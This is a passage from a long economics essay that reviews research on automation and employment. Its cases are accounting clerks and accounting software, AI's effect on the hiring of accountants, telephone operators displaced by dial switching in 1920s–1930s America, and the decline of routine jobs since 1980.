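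On Autor and Thompson's figures, the number of clerks fell by only about 1 per cent a year. Ordinary turnover could have absorbed that, as it could have with tellers, if it was anywhere near as high as it is now. The BBC article may therefore be wrong to claim that spreadsheet programs put hundreds of thousands of clerks out of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of clerks to fall by 6 per cent between 2024 and 2034, but it still expects about 170,000 openings a year, more than a tenth of the jobs in the occupation. The average clerk is now 49, according to Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks*, several years older than the average American worker. One would expect this if employers had kept their existing clerks and hired fewer young ones, although people may also take up bookkeeping later in life.

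### Why clerks' pay rose while their numbers fell

Autor and Thompson are mainly interested in a puzzle about pay. They compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who keep track of a firm's stock. In 1980 both groups spent much of their time on routine tasks. Computers took over many of those tasks in both occupations, but the results were very different. The wages below are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

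| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: employment | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks: average wage | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks: employment | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks: average wage | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Clerks' pay and employment did not fall together, as they should have if computers had simply reduced the demand for clerks. Autor and Thompson argue that the outcome depended on which tasks computers took over. Accounting software did the simpler part of the accounting clerk's job, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and those who could were worth more. In the stockroom, scanners and inventory systems did the harder part, such as tracking goods and calculating prices, and left the counting and shelving.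 Almost anyone could do that work, so many more people took these jobs and pay fell.

Their formal model ranks workers by expertise, *e*, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and ranks tasks by the expertise they require, *t*. A worker can do a task only if *e* is at least *t*, except for generic tasks, which anybody can do. Each occupation combines generic tasks with more demanding ones, the hardest of which Autor and Thompson label φ. Each worker must do all the tasks in the occupation that machines don't do. In the usual task models, by contrast, firms can assign each task separately to whoever does it best. Automation starts with the easiest non-generic tasks and works upwards, so at any time machines do all the non-generic tasks between 0 and a level *I*.

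In Autor and Thompson's illustration of the model, half of an occupation's tasks are generic. If the hardest task requires expertise of 0.6, the other half lie between 0 and 0.6, and only the 40 per cent of workers with expertise of at least 0.6 can enter the occupation. When automation reaches 0.3, machines do a quarter of the tasks, and workers have more time for the rest and produce more. Their pay rises, and nobody new can compete with them because the hardest task still requires expertise of 0.6. Once automation reaches 0.6, only generic work remains. Everyone qualifies, newcomers arrive, and pay drops at once to the level of unskilled work. Employment in the occupation slowly declines again as automation advances further. The same technology can therefore raise a worker's pay for years and then make that worker's expertise worthless. In the model, automation always increases total output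 but never makes everyone better off.

Autor and Thompson's model assumes that demand for each occupation's output is elastic, so higher productivity never creates a surplus of workers. They acknowledge that the fall in accounting clerks has another plausible explanation: businesses wanted a limited amount of bookkeeping, and productive clerks soon supplied it. This explanation deserves more weight than they give it. In their model, an occupation that loses its easier tasks keeps the same number of workers and shrinks only relative to others. The number of accounting clerks fell by half a million, so something besides rising expertise must have reduced it, and weaker demand is an obvious candidate.

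### Measuring expertise from job descriptions

To test the model on all 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that did not depend on pay or qualifications. They used the vocabulary of job descriptions. Specialists coin words for things they often discuss, so a rare word that turns up mainly in one subject suggests specialised knowledge. A published index gives each English word a score for how common it is and how widely it occurs across subjects:

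score = 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

Here *U* is the word's frequency per million words, adjusted for its spread across subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is roughly a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtracted each score from 100 so that a higher number meant more expertise. They then averaged the results over the words in each task and over the tasks in each occupation.

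The method makes some mistakes. It rates "mop" as an expert word because the word is uncommon in print, and it rates a physicist's task of devising procedures to test materials as ordinary. Autor and Thompson corrected some of these errors with a list of 3,000 words that American nine- and ten-year-olds know. They had no good remedy for managers, whose vague job descriptions make them seem less expert than they are. Overall, though, the measure tracks pay. Occupations one standard deviation higher on the scale paid about 16 per cent more in 1980 and 31 log points more in 2018. After allowing for workers' education, the differences were about 14 and 17 log points.

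To see how jobs had changed, they compared the US government's occupational handbook for 1977 with its database for 2018. The two almost never describe a task in the same words, so they used a language model to turn each description into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. If the lists for two descriptions were close enough, they treated them as the same task. They set the cut-off after checking 600 proposed matches by hand. For file clerks, the comparison showed that operating a keypunch had disappeared and that entering data into computer systems was new. They then calculated how the disappearance of old tasks and the arrival of new ones had changed each occupation's average expertise:

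change in expertise = (tasks kept, 1977 − all tasks, 1977) + (all tasks, 2018 − tasks kept, 2018)

Each term is an average score. The first bracket is positive if the tasks that disappeared were easier than the rest, and the second is positive if the new tasks were harder. Comparing descriptions only within the same year prevents changes in the wording of surviving tasks from affecting the result.

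### What the estimates show

The results broadly fit the model. If an occupation's expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation per decade, its wages grew by about 1.8 per cent more per decade than those of an occupation with no change, and its employment grew by about 5 per cent less. These figures allow for the number of tasks and for 12 broad groups of occupations. By contrast, a 10 per cent increase in the number of tasks went with wages about 3 per cent higher and employment about 14 per cent higher. More tasks seem to raise the demand for workers in an occupation, while harder tasks reduce the supply of people who can do them.

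These relationships are statistically clear but explain little of what happened to any one occupation. On its own, the change in expertise accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in wage growth between occupations and a little over 2 per cent of the variation in employment growth. The employment result also depends mostly on the tasks that disappeared, as the estimate for new tasks is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

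Something other than automation could also have changed both wages and tasks, so Autor and Thompson ran another test. Routine tasks made up two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared after 1977 but only about a sixth of the new ones. For each occupation, they calculated how much average expertise would have changed if every routine task had vanished in 1977, and used this to predict what happened later. Wages rose in occupations that losing routine tasks would have made more expert, and fell in those it would have made less expert. This is their best evidence that automation caused the split in wages, because the prediction uses only what the jobs were like in 1977.

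The same test is much less convincing for employment. Across all the occupations tested, predicted expertise had no clear relationship with job growth. A strong negative relationship appeared only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations that had almost collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, and two kinds of factory machine operator. They dropped these because their model assumes that every occupation keeps some work that machines can't do, but these occupations are especially relevant to displacement. The test also leaves out bank tellers, typists and mail carriers, because the researchers' classification treated all their 1977 tasks as routine, leaving none from which to calculate a prediction.

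### Whose pay went up?

The 39 per cent rise in accounting clerks' average pay does not mean that individual clerks received a 39 per cent raise. A clerk aged 27 in 1980 would have been 65 in 2018, so the two averages must cover mostly different people. As with tellers, the average may have risen partly because low-paid workers left, or because employers filled vacancies with better-qualified people.

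The departure of low-paid clerks is unlikely to explain the whole rise. If nobody's pay had changed, nobody had joined the occupation and the worst-paid 32 per cent had left, those who left would have had to earn only about $6.40 an hour to produce the full increase, less than half the 1980 average. This calculation uses Autor and Thompson's averages, which are based on the logarithms of wages. Better-qualified recruits could explain much more of the rise. Across all clerical and administrative jobs, the proportion of workers with a degree rose from about 10 per cent in 1980 to about 23 per cent in 2018, based on the rate of change that Autor and Thompson report.

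The rise is also less remarkable when compared with wage growth more widely. Their figures imply that average real wages grew over the period by roughly 26 per cent for all US workers and roughly 41 per cent for women. Data USA reports that nearly 87 per cent of accounting clerks are women. Accounting clerks' wages therefore grew much faster than those of clerical workers in general, which rose by about 16 per cent, but no faster than the average working woman's. Some of the rise may have come from the education and experience that women were gaining in many occupations, rather than from a reward for expertise.

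Autor and Thompson recognise this problem and tried to divide each occupation's wage change into a part due to the kinds of people working in it and a part due to what the occupation paid similar people. Their results suggest that both mattered, but the estimates were too imprecise to show how much each contributed. The expertise framework explains well why pay and employment in an occupation can move in opposite directions, but it does not establish that the clerks of 1980 were better off.

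Inventory clerks show the opposite danger, that a table of the job mix can hide losses to workers in a growing occupation. Their numbers almost tripled. In the model, the newcomers gain because a better job has opened up to them, but the *incumbents*, who were there before the technology arrived, lose the advantage of knowing how to do something difficult. If a clerk's pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour, someone working 2,000 hours a year would lose about $3,700 a year. Here too, the average might have fallen only because the newcomers earned less.

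### When firms turn to software because accountants are scarce

Kim and colleagues found that a shortage of workers could come before the adoption of accounting software, whereas most accounts assume that firms bought the software and then needed fewer people. They studied 2.4 million private American firms using online CVs, which record each person's successive jobs, and dated each firm's adoption of the software by the first employee who mentioned it. Between 1999 and 2008, each extra dollar in accountants' hourly pay in a state was associated with a 1.5 to 1.8 per cent increase in the number of firms adopting the software the following year.

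Higher pay and new software might both be signs of a growing economy, so Kim and colleagues looked for a change in the demand for accountants that did not come from private firms. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, imposed new accounting checks on public companies, which needed many more accountants as a result. The pressure was greatest in states with few accountants per public company. After the rules took effect in 2004, accountants' hourly pay rose by $1.11 more in those states than in the states with the most accountants per public company, and more private firms there adopted accounting software. Adoption of antivirus software did not follow this pattern, so the result probably did not just reflect a general enthusiasm for computers.

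The number of accountants per private firm also fell more in these states. Kim and colleagues interpret this as displacement by software, but their data show that accountants in those states became more likely to leave private firms and small accounting practices for public companies and the largest audit firms. Some of the vacancies at private firms must have come from these moves, and the firms may have bought software because they couldn't replace the accountants who left. If so, the software took over tasks without displacing the accountants who had done them.

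Accountants who remained at private firms more often reported work in purchasing, planning and inventory management. The increase was real but small. In the states with the worst shortages, the share doing operational or strategic work rose 0.64 percentage points more than in the states with the mildest. The shortage itself may explain part of this increase, because a firm that has lost staff is likely to ask its remaining employees to do more kinds of work, whatever software it uses.

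### Fewer students, fewer vacancies

Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter's more recent *Technological Investment and Accounting* (2024) examines whether software has reduced the demand for accountants. Accounting majors fell from 22 per cent of US undergraduate business graduates in 1990 to 14 per cent in 2021, while finance majors rose from 10 to 16 per cent. The accounting profession often blames the cost of the fifth year of college and the dullness of the work, but Friedman and colleagues suspected weak demand. If students were staying away for other reasons, employers should have had to pay more for the few accountants available. Instead, the median pay of accounting majors went from about $5,000 a year below that of finance majors to $17,000 below in about a decade.

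Friedman and colleagues then compared industries between 2009 and 2019. When an industry's software spending rose by 11 per cent, about a normal year's growth, it employed 0.8 per cent more accounting majors, 1.7 per cent more of other business majors and 2.4 per cent more finance majors. Pay rose for finance majors and fell slightly for accounting majors. Software was therefore associated with slower growth in accounting jobs, not with a loss of them. They also found that when the pay gap between finance and accounting widened in a state, fewer students there later chose accounting.

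This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that expensive accountants lead firms to buy software, even though Sutherland and Vetter worked on both studies. Both findings could be true, because a shortage of accountants may prompt firms to buy software, which may then weaken demand for the next cohort of graduates. Reverse causation alone can't easily explain Friedman and colleagues' results, because industries that bought software in response to a shortage should have been paying accountants more, not less.

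Some older workers were harmed as well as students. As software spending grew, pay fell significantly for accounting majors in the oldest quarter of the workforce, but it rose for those who had also studied a technology subject. The data don't follow individual accountants, but they suggest that the new work went disproportionately to people with newer skills. If so, experienced accountants could lose out even while the occupation was growing.

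Employment of accountants and auditors fell sharply for a time, and in 2021 it was 17 per cent below its 2019 peak (Fortune, 2022). Companies were still trying to hire, so mass dismissals are an unlikely explanation. The decline in accounting students may have ended too, since Fortune reported in 2024 that accounting majors' share of students on one online platform had begun to recover. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of accountants to grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034 and the number of clerks to fall.

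Artificial intelligence has also started to affect the hiring of accountants. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *AI and the accounting profession* (2026) describes research by Jens Böke, Daniela De la Parra, John Gallemore and Stephen Glaeser on more than 76 million job advertisements from about 6,800 public companies. For each specialist that a company hired to combine AI with accounting, it advertised about five fewer jobs requiring accounting skills, including about two traditional posts such as auditor or tax specialist. Companies that used more AI also filed their annual reports about five days sooner and paid less for audits, with no increase in serious errors. These are associations, and a company already reorganising its finance department might have both hired the specialist and cut the other posts. The data end in 2023 and mostly concern machine learning that predates generative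 AI, so they provide little evidence of what current systems can do.

Gallemore gives the example of a manager who once needed 10 or 20 junior accountants and now needs perhaps two to oversee the process. Job advertisements can't show whether a company gets down to two by dismissing people or by recruiting fewer graduates. If it recruits fewer graduates, the people who lose out are those who studied accounting and never got a first job in it.

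## Dial telephones and the operators they replaced

Telephone operators once connected every call by hand, until automatic switching took over most of their work. As the Conversable Economist notes, people often cite the case to show that workers who lose their jobs to machines find others. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) followed individual operators in American cities from one census to the next between 1920 and 1940, which isn't possible with the figures for tellers and clerks. Young women who reached working age after the machines arrived were about as likely to have a job as those in earlier cohorts, but many of the existing operators ended up in worse-paid work or none.

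### From switchboard to dial

Under manual switching, every telephone in a district had a line to the local exchange. When a light on the switchboard showed that a caller was waiting, an operator asked for the number and plugged a wire into the matching socket. If the call was for another exchange, a second operator completed the connection. At busy times the first operator might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour and the second 800 to 1,000, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021).

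Nearly all operators were white, American-born women, and most were 25 or younger. Their main employer was the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which owned most of the country's regional telephone companies and was the largest employer in the United States. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, so the job employed many women over time. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14 per cent of white women born in the United States around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

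Dial telephones let callers connect local calls themselves. Each turn of the dial sent an electrical signal that moved switches at the exchange until they completed a circuit. A *cutover* from manual to dial service took two or three years to prepare, because the company had to install machinery, distribute new telephones and print new directories. Technicians then made the change in a few minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday, by cutting the wires out of the manual switchboards and connecting them to the machines. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, but AT&T's engineers expected large cities to need up to 80 per cent fewer of them.

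### Why cities switched at different times

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented automatic switching in 1889. AT&T did not open its first dial exchange until 1919, and it closed its last manual one in 1978. Part of the delay arose because operators also timed calls for billing and helped callers who had the wrong number. Telephone numbers had to change too, because they began with the name of an exchange, which nobody could dial until engineers put letters beside the digits.

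The machines also spread slowly because they saved much less money in small towns than in cities. A network with *N* subscribers has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible connections, so doubling the number of subscribers roughly quadruples the connections. Manual switching therefore became disproportionately expensive as cities grew. By 1940, dial service had reached 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied, but only 31 per cent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 per cent of the rest.

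The Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AT&T would have switched to dial faster if it had not been a monopoly. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that regulated monopoly explains the delay, because regulators let AT&T charge more when it invested in equipment, and Britain and Australia took even longer to finish switching. But state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison doesn't show how fast competing companies would have switched.

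The effects of dial service can be measured because cities adopted it at different times. City size was the main influence on timing, but regional managers made the decisions, and similar towns could switch years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924. Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Between those dates, Lowell gives some indication of what would have happened in Lawrence without dial service.

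This comparison would be misleading if companies had automated where workers were scarce, because displaced operators would have found new jobs easily there anyway. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that young women's employment had been growing unusually fast in cities that were about to switch to dial. Their results also held when they accounted for the job growth expected from each city's mix of industries.

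Most of the change does not show in national headcounts. Telephone companies employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 153,000 in 1940, although machines served 60 per cent of AT&T's telephones by 1940. Over the same period, the number of operators who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 fell from about 92,000 to 42,000, while the number of all other operators rose from about 42,000 to 110,000.

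### The young women who came later

Feigenbaum and Gross dated the cutovers using AT&T's records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They concentrated on 2,846 cities that had no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because these usually switched all at once; 261 of them had switched by 1940. Their *event study* lines up cities by the number of years before or after their cutover and compares them with cities of similar size that had not switched. Because each census from 1910 to 1940 counted a new group of 16- to 25-year-olds, the event study mostly describes people entering the workforce, not the operators who lost their jobs.

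The number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent after a cutover to dial service, and it stayed down. This removed nearly 2 per cent of all the jobs held by young, white, American-born women. Because turnover was high, the loss affected many more people than the number who held these jobs at any one time. Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that as many as 10 to 15 per cent of the women in some cohorts may have lost the chance of a first job at the switchboard.

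Yet the proportion of these young women in work did not fall. The best estimate is a rise of 0.03 percentage points, and there was no clear change in the proportion who were married or at school. The operator jobs lost amounted to 0.66 for every 100 young women in the city, including those who did not work, so the proportion in work would have fallen by 0.66 points if nothing had replaced them. The estimate does not rule out a fall of that size, because its 95 per cent margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. A separate comparison of larger cities also found no fall, but with an even wider margin.

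The evidence on occupations makes it more likely that other jobs replaced the lost operator jobs. For every 100 young women at work, about 1.5 fewer were operators after a cutover, but increases in other occupations almost equalled that loss. About 0.8 more worked in restaurants, 0.5 more were typists, stenographers or secretaries, and 0.1 more worked in beauty parlours.

Secretarial jobs paid about as well as switchboard work. An earlier version of the study, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020), gives women's weekly pay from a 1926 survey of employers in 18 cities. The median was about $22.00 for switchboard operators, $20.97 for junior stenographers and $20.50 for experienced typists. Restaurant work paid less, and the youngest women were the most likely to end up there. For every 100 working women aged 16 to 20, restaurant jobs grew by 1.2 after a cutover and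 secretarial jobs by 0.5. Among those aged 21 to 25, restaurant jobs grew by 0.4 and secretarial jobs by about 0.6.

Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the typical pay of the occupations young women held fell by about 1 per cent as a result, and by nearly 2 per cent for those under 21. A fall is plausible, but the lost operator jobs can hardly account for one this large. Only about 1.5 in 100 working women would otherwise have been operators, so for the average to fall by 1 per cent, each of these would-be operators would have had to lose about two-thirds of an average wage. Either the true fall was smaller or other young women in these cities were also moving into lower-paid work.

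### Finding the same women ten years later

Researchers usually link people across censuses by name, birthplace and year of birth. This fails for women who changed their surnames when they married. In Feigenbaum and Gross's example, borrowed from *The Great Gatsby*, an operator listed as Daisy Fay in 1920 would appear as Daisy Buchanan in 1930. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this problem with FamilySearch, a public genealogy website where people build family trees and attach historical records to their relatives. If a user had attached both census entries to the same woman, they could follow her.

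Feigenbaum and Gross started with about 157,000 women who were operators in 1920 or 1930. They found 36 per cent of them on the website and traced about half of those to the next census, which left 27,473 women, or 17.5 per cent of the original group. Women in large families were much easier to find than those who lived alone, so they gave extra weight to the kinds of women they had trouble tracing to make the sample more representative.

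Weighting can correct only for characteristics that the census recorded. Operators who made a career of the job and left no descendants may be especially hard to trace, and they had the most to lose. However, the researchers traced women at about the same rate in cities with and without a cutover, so gaps in the family trees are unlikely to explain differences between the two.

They also compared the operators with similar women who did other work. For each operator, they looked for other working women in the same census district, an area of roughly 1,000 people. The women had to be within five years of the operator's age and match her on race, marital status, whether they had children, and whether they and their parents were American-born. About 21 women qualified for each operator, and the researchers traced an average of 4.7 of them to the next census.

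They then estimated this equation:

outcome ten years later = β₁ × (operator × cutover) + β₂ × operator + city-and-decade effect + personal characteristics + error

*Operator* is 1 for an operator and 0 for one of her neighbours. *Cutover* is 1 if the city switched during the decade and 0 if it did not. The city-and-decade effect absorbs anything that affected all the women in a city, such as the closure of a large factory. β₂ is the difference between operators and their neighbours in cities that kept manual switching. β₁ is the change in that difference where the city switched, and it measures what the cutover did to operators. Leaving aside the personal characteristics, it amounts to a subtraction:

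β₁ = (operators − neighbours in cities with a cutover) − (operators − neighbours in cities without one)

In cities without a cutover, operators were 24.6 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to be working as telephone-company operators ten years later. In cities with one, they were 15.9 points more likely, a difference (β₁) of −8.7 points. A stricter version of the test, which compares each operator only with her own matched neighbours, gives −8.1 points.

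### What happened to the operators

Feigenbaum and Gross repeated the calculation for other outcomes and for three age groups. The table gives their estimates as changes per 100 women who were operators at the start of the decade. The row for other occupations is the number needed to make each column add up, not one of their estimates.

| Ten years later | All ages | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
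|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone-company operator | −8.7 | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
| Other job in a telephone company | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.7 |
| Operator in another industry | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Any other occupation | +3.1 | −0.4 | +3.4 | +4.8 |
| Not working | +4.2 | +4.1 | +2.6 | +6.6 |

About half of the women who would otherwise still have been operators were doing other work, and the other half were not working. The losses were greatest for women aged 26 and over. In the stricter test, 12.0 fewer of every 100 of these women were still operators and 7.5 more were out of work. In that test, the estimates of how many younger women stopped working are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

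These effects may seem small beside the fall of 50 to 80 per cent in the number of young operators because most of those operators would have left within ten years anyway. A cutover could therefore put relatively few of them out of a job they would still have held. Experienced women were also better placed to keep their posts, because the remaining long-distance and enquiry work was harder than local switching. Telephone companies seem to have achieved much of the reduction by hiring fewer young women, as banks could have done with tellers. Most of the young women who would otherwise have become operators found other jobs, but older incumbents often did not.

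Operators who were still working also tended to be in worse-paid occupations than they would have been without a cutover. The census did not record wages until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross assigned each occupation the 1940 median earnings of the women in it. A decade later, former and continuing operators in cities without a cutover held jobs that paid about 8 per cent more than their neighbours'. In cities with a cutover, the advantage was only about 2 per cent. The published article describes this as a 5 per cent fall for one group and an 8 per cent rise for the other, but the regression compares levels of pay between women, not changes over time.

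A cutover also made operators about 10 percentage points more likely to move to a lower-paying band of occupations. The effect on pay was clearest for women under 26. For older women who remained in work, the stricter test showed no reliable effect, so the main harm to them seems to have been leaving work altogether. These figures don't include pay cuts within the same occupation, which a senior operator might have taken if she started again at another exchange.

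In the linked records, cutovers had no detectable effect on marriage among younger operators, and there is only weak evidence of an increase among those aged 26 and over. Newspapers, however, sometimes suggested that the operators would marry instead of looking for work. The *Indianapolis Star* headed a 1925 article "Cupid Beats Out Old Man Hunger". Operators became somewhat more likely to move away after cutovers, especially the older ones.

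Feigenbaum and Gross rely on censuses taken ten years apart, which cannot show how long a woman was unemployed in between. They therefore also cite a 1933 report by Ethel Best for the US Department of Labor's Women's Bureau, which surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some in other cities, and 33 had jobs in other industries. Ten of the 33 worked in shops, eight in offices, seven on private switchboards and four in factories, and the others included waitresses, nurses and beauticians. The other 27 women surveyed, about a third, had not found work. Many of the women who had found work had been unemployed for a time and were earning less than before.

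The telephone companies helped some of these women by asking local businesses to find work for them. The survey is small and has no comparison group, but it records hardship that the census would miss. A woman who spent a year out of work in 1928 and had a secretarial job by 1930 would look like a success in the linked data.

### Why later cohorts still found work

Feigenbaum and Gross believe that employers found new uses for the young women telephone companies no longer needed. They reached this view partly by testing five other explanations. If they are right, this is an example of Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect.

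The researchers found no evidence in the 1940 census that young women had to accept lower pay to find work, but the test was weak. It used a single year of wage data and only 72 cutovers, and it could not rule out a 10 per cent change in wages in either direction. They had better evidence that would-be operators had not pushed other people out of secretarial and restaurant jobs, since young, white, American-born women's share of those jobs did not rise.

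The machines created little work for these women. The technicians who maintained them were nearly all men, and young women's employment elsewhere in the telephone companies did not grow. There is also little sign of a productivity effect, since telephone charges usually rose after a cutover and dialling saved an average of only 2.4 seconds a call, or about an hour and a half a year for each business telephone. The number of mechanics, lorry drivers and electricians did not grow after cutovers, which suggests that cars and electricity did not happen to spread through the same cities at the same time.

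The direct evidence for new uses comes from secretarial work, which grew after cutovers mostly in local industries that had not employed typists, stenographers or secretaries by 1900. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take patient notes, for example, putting an existing skill to a new use. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some employers may have wanted such staff all along but could not compete with the telephone company for them. The earlier version of the study reports that help-wanted advertisements for typists and waitresses rose by roughly 20 per cent after cutovers.

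This is a reasonable explanation for the secretarial jobs, but restaurants absorbed more of the young women, and the researchers found no similar spread of waitressing into new industries. Restaurants may have just needed more staff for the work they already did. Ordinary growth in offices and restaurants may even explain the whole recovery. In a city with 1,000 young women at work, a cutover eliminated about 15 jobs, which that growth could have made up for within a few years. The comparison with other cities counts against this simpler account, because offices and restaurants were growing there too, but the estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter.

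The recovery also depended on local conditions and was weaker in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, where many of the jobs went to men. In the cities that suffered most in the first years of the Great Depression, young women's employment fell after cutovers, and it fell more where the local slump was worse. So although entrants had no old career to lose, they still needed other employers to be hiring.

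### What carries over to other occupations

Telephone operators were unusually young and rarely stayed long. Today's bookkeeping and accounting clerks are much older on average, so the results for operators aged 26 and over are probably the better guide for them. Even that comparison is imperfect, because women in the 1920s were far more likely than women today to stop working as they grew older. Job losses interrupt more careers in an occupation where most people expect to work until retirement.

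Telephone companies recruited young white women. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that these women had access to a wider range of jobs than other women did. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, and many office jobs were also open mainly to young white women. Displaced workers who faced more discrimination might have fared worse.

Having a single dominant employer could hurt or help displaced operators. An operator whose exchange switched to dial could not take her skill to a rival, but a company that controlled exchanges in many cities could transfer her. The company also knew years ahead when each exchange would switch and could let the workforce shrink through turnover. At 40 per cent turnover a year, only about 36 of every 100 operators would remain after two years if all were equally likely to leave. But the switchboards had to be fully staffed until the final night, so the company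 still needed temporary operators to replace those who left.

Mechanical switching also did only one task and replaced the people who did it, so its effects are easier to identify than those of computers, which take over some tasks and assist with others. It did not threaten the other jobs that displaced operators could turn to, such as typing and waiting tables. A technology that affected many occupations at once could also threaten those jobs.

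Feigenbaum and Gross expected most present-day automation to arrive less abruptly than the cutovers did, which would give young people more time to choose other careers. The telephone data can't test this forecast about how quickly firms adopt technology. The cutovers were sudden within each city but took almost 60 years to cover the country. An operator who lost her job in 1925 could still look for the same work in the next town, as some of the women in Best's survey did. She couldn't have done that if every city had switched in the same year.

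## Computers and routine jobs in the United States since 1980

Dial switching replaced people at one task in one occupation, but computers spread through nearly all occupations. Economists have therefore compared hundreds of occupations to see which grew and which shrank. Most of these comparisons use repeated surveys of different people. Only a few American studies follow individual clerks and factory workers whose jobs were disappearing.

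### Which tasks computers took over

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, proposed the explanation on which most later research builds. They called a task routine if a computer could do it by following explicit rules, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line or adding up a column of figures. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque were not routine, because people do both without being able to state the rules they follow, and nobody in 2003 could program a computer to do either. They argued that computers replace people at routine tasks and make people more productive at other tasks. For example, a lawyer can argue better after using a computer to search past cases thoroughly.

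Their model reduces this to one equation:

output = (routine labour + computers)^(1 − β) × (non-routine labour)^β

Computers and routine workers can do the same work, so no employer will pay a person more for it than a computer would cost. Pay for routine work therefore falls as computing gets cheaper. As firms buy more computing, each hour of non-routine work becomes more valuable. Workers then choose whichever kind of work pays them more.

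A hypothetical clerk can do ten units of routine work an hour or five of non-routine work. At $2 a routine unit and $3 a non-routine unit, the clerk earns $20 an hour from routine work and could earn only $15 from non-routine work. If cheaper computers push the prices to $1 and $3.50, routine work pays $10 an hour and non-routine work $17.50. The clerk switches to the more demanding work but still earns $2.50 an hour less than before. A move that looks like progress in a table of occupations can therefore be a worker's way of limiting a loss of pay.

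In their model, Autor and colleagues also assume that the clerk can switch jobs. They note that if workers were tied to particular tasks, cheaper computers would have the same effect on the productivity of each task but would not move anyone to a different job. Because movement into better work is an assumption of the theory, evidence that the theory predicts the job mix correctly does not show that workers moved.

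To test the theory, Autor and colleagues used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a handbook in which government examiners rated what each job required. They matched these ratings to employment data and scored jobs by their rank in 1960, so that the average score that year was 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the shift in the job mix raised the average score for managing and dealing with people by 11.5 points and for analytical work by 6.8 points. It lowered the score for routine mental work by 8.7 points and for routine manual work by 4.3 points. Both kinds of routine work had been growing in the 1960s.

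Industries that had relied more on routine work tended to adopt computers more. For every 10 percentage points more routine work an industry had in 1960, the share of its workers using computers in 1997 was about 13 percentage points higher on average. But the share of routine work explained only a tenth of the variation in adoption between industries, so firms evidently had other reasons to computerise.

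### The same job title, different work

An economy can do less routine work because routine occupations shrink or because the work inside each occupation changes. A standard formula separates the two:

change in the average = Σ (change in share × average score) + Σ (average share × change in score)

The first sum covers shifts between occupations and the second covers changes within them. Suppose that in the earlier example of 100 bookkeepers and 50 accountants, routine tasks take up 80 per cent of a bookkeeper's time and 40 per cent of an accountant's. The average across all 150 workers is 66.7 per cent. Ten years later there are 70 bookkeepers and 80 accountants, and software has cut the bookkeepers' routine time to 70 per cent. The average is now 54 per cent. It has fallen by 12.7 points, 7 from the shift towards accounting and 5.7 from the change within bookkeeping.

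Autor and colleagues use secretaries as an example of change within an occupation. In 1976 the Department of Labor described secretaries as people who typed, took shorthand and relieved their employers of routine duties. By 2000 it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. A secretary could have stayed in her job and learned the new skills, an upward move that would not show up in counts of workers by occupation. Or her employer could have replaced her with someone who already had those skills.

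Autor and colleagues compared the handbook's 1977 and 1991 ratings to see how common such changes were. They estimate that between 1980 and 1998, changes in tasks due to computers raised college-educated workers' share of employment by 3.7 percentage points a decade. Shifts between occupations produced 2.2 of these points, and changes within occupations produced the rest, about 40 per cent. This estimate uses the task changes that their equations predict from the spread of computers. When they instead used the changes that examiners had recorded, those within occupations added nothing to the demand for graduates, because changes in routine mental work and in analytical work offset each other. The 40 per cent figure is therefore much less certain than it looks, although the recorded changes may be too small because the examiners had not reassessed every job.

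Later research gives more weight to changes within occupations. In *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) applied the same kind of split to the years from 2005 to 2015 and found that most of the change in what workers do came from changes within occupations. If they are right, many workers have had to adapt without changing occupation, and the shift in the job mix understates how much work has changed.

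### The shrinking middle

Routine jobs have tended to pay middling wages, so as they declined, well-paid and badly paid occupations both gained share at the expense of those in between. Economists call this *job polarisation*. Cortes and colleagues, whose monthly accounting of the labour market appeared earlier, sorted jobs into four broad groups. The table gives the percentage of all Americans aged 16 to 75 who worked in each.

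| Type of job | Typical occupations | 1976–1989 | 1990–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine cognitive | Managers, professionals | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| Routine cognitive | Sales and office staff | 16.6 | 17.1 |
| Routine manual | Factory, building and transport workers | 18.7 | 15.8 |
| Non-routine manual | Service workers | 8.9 | 10.3 |

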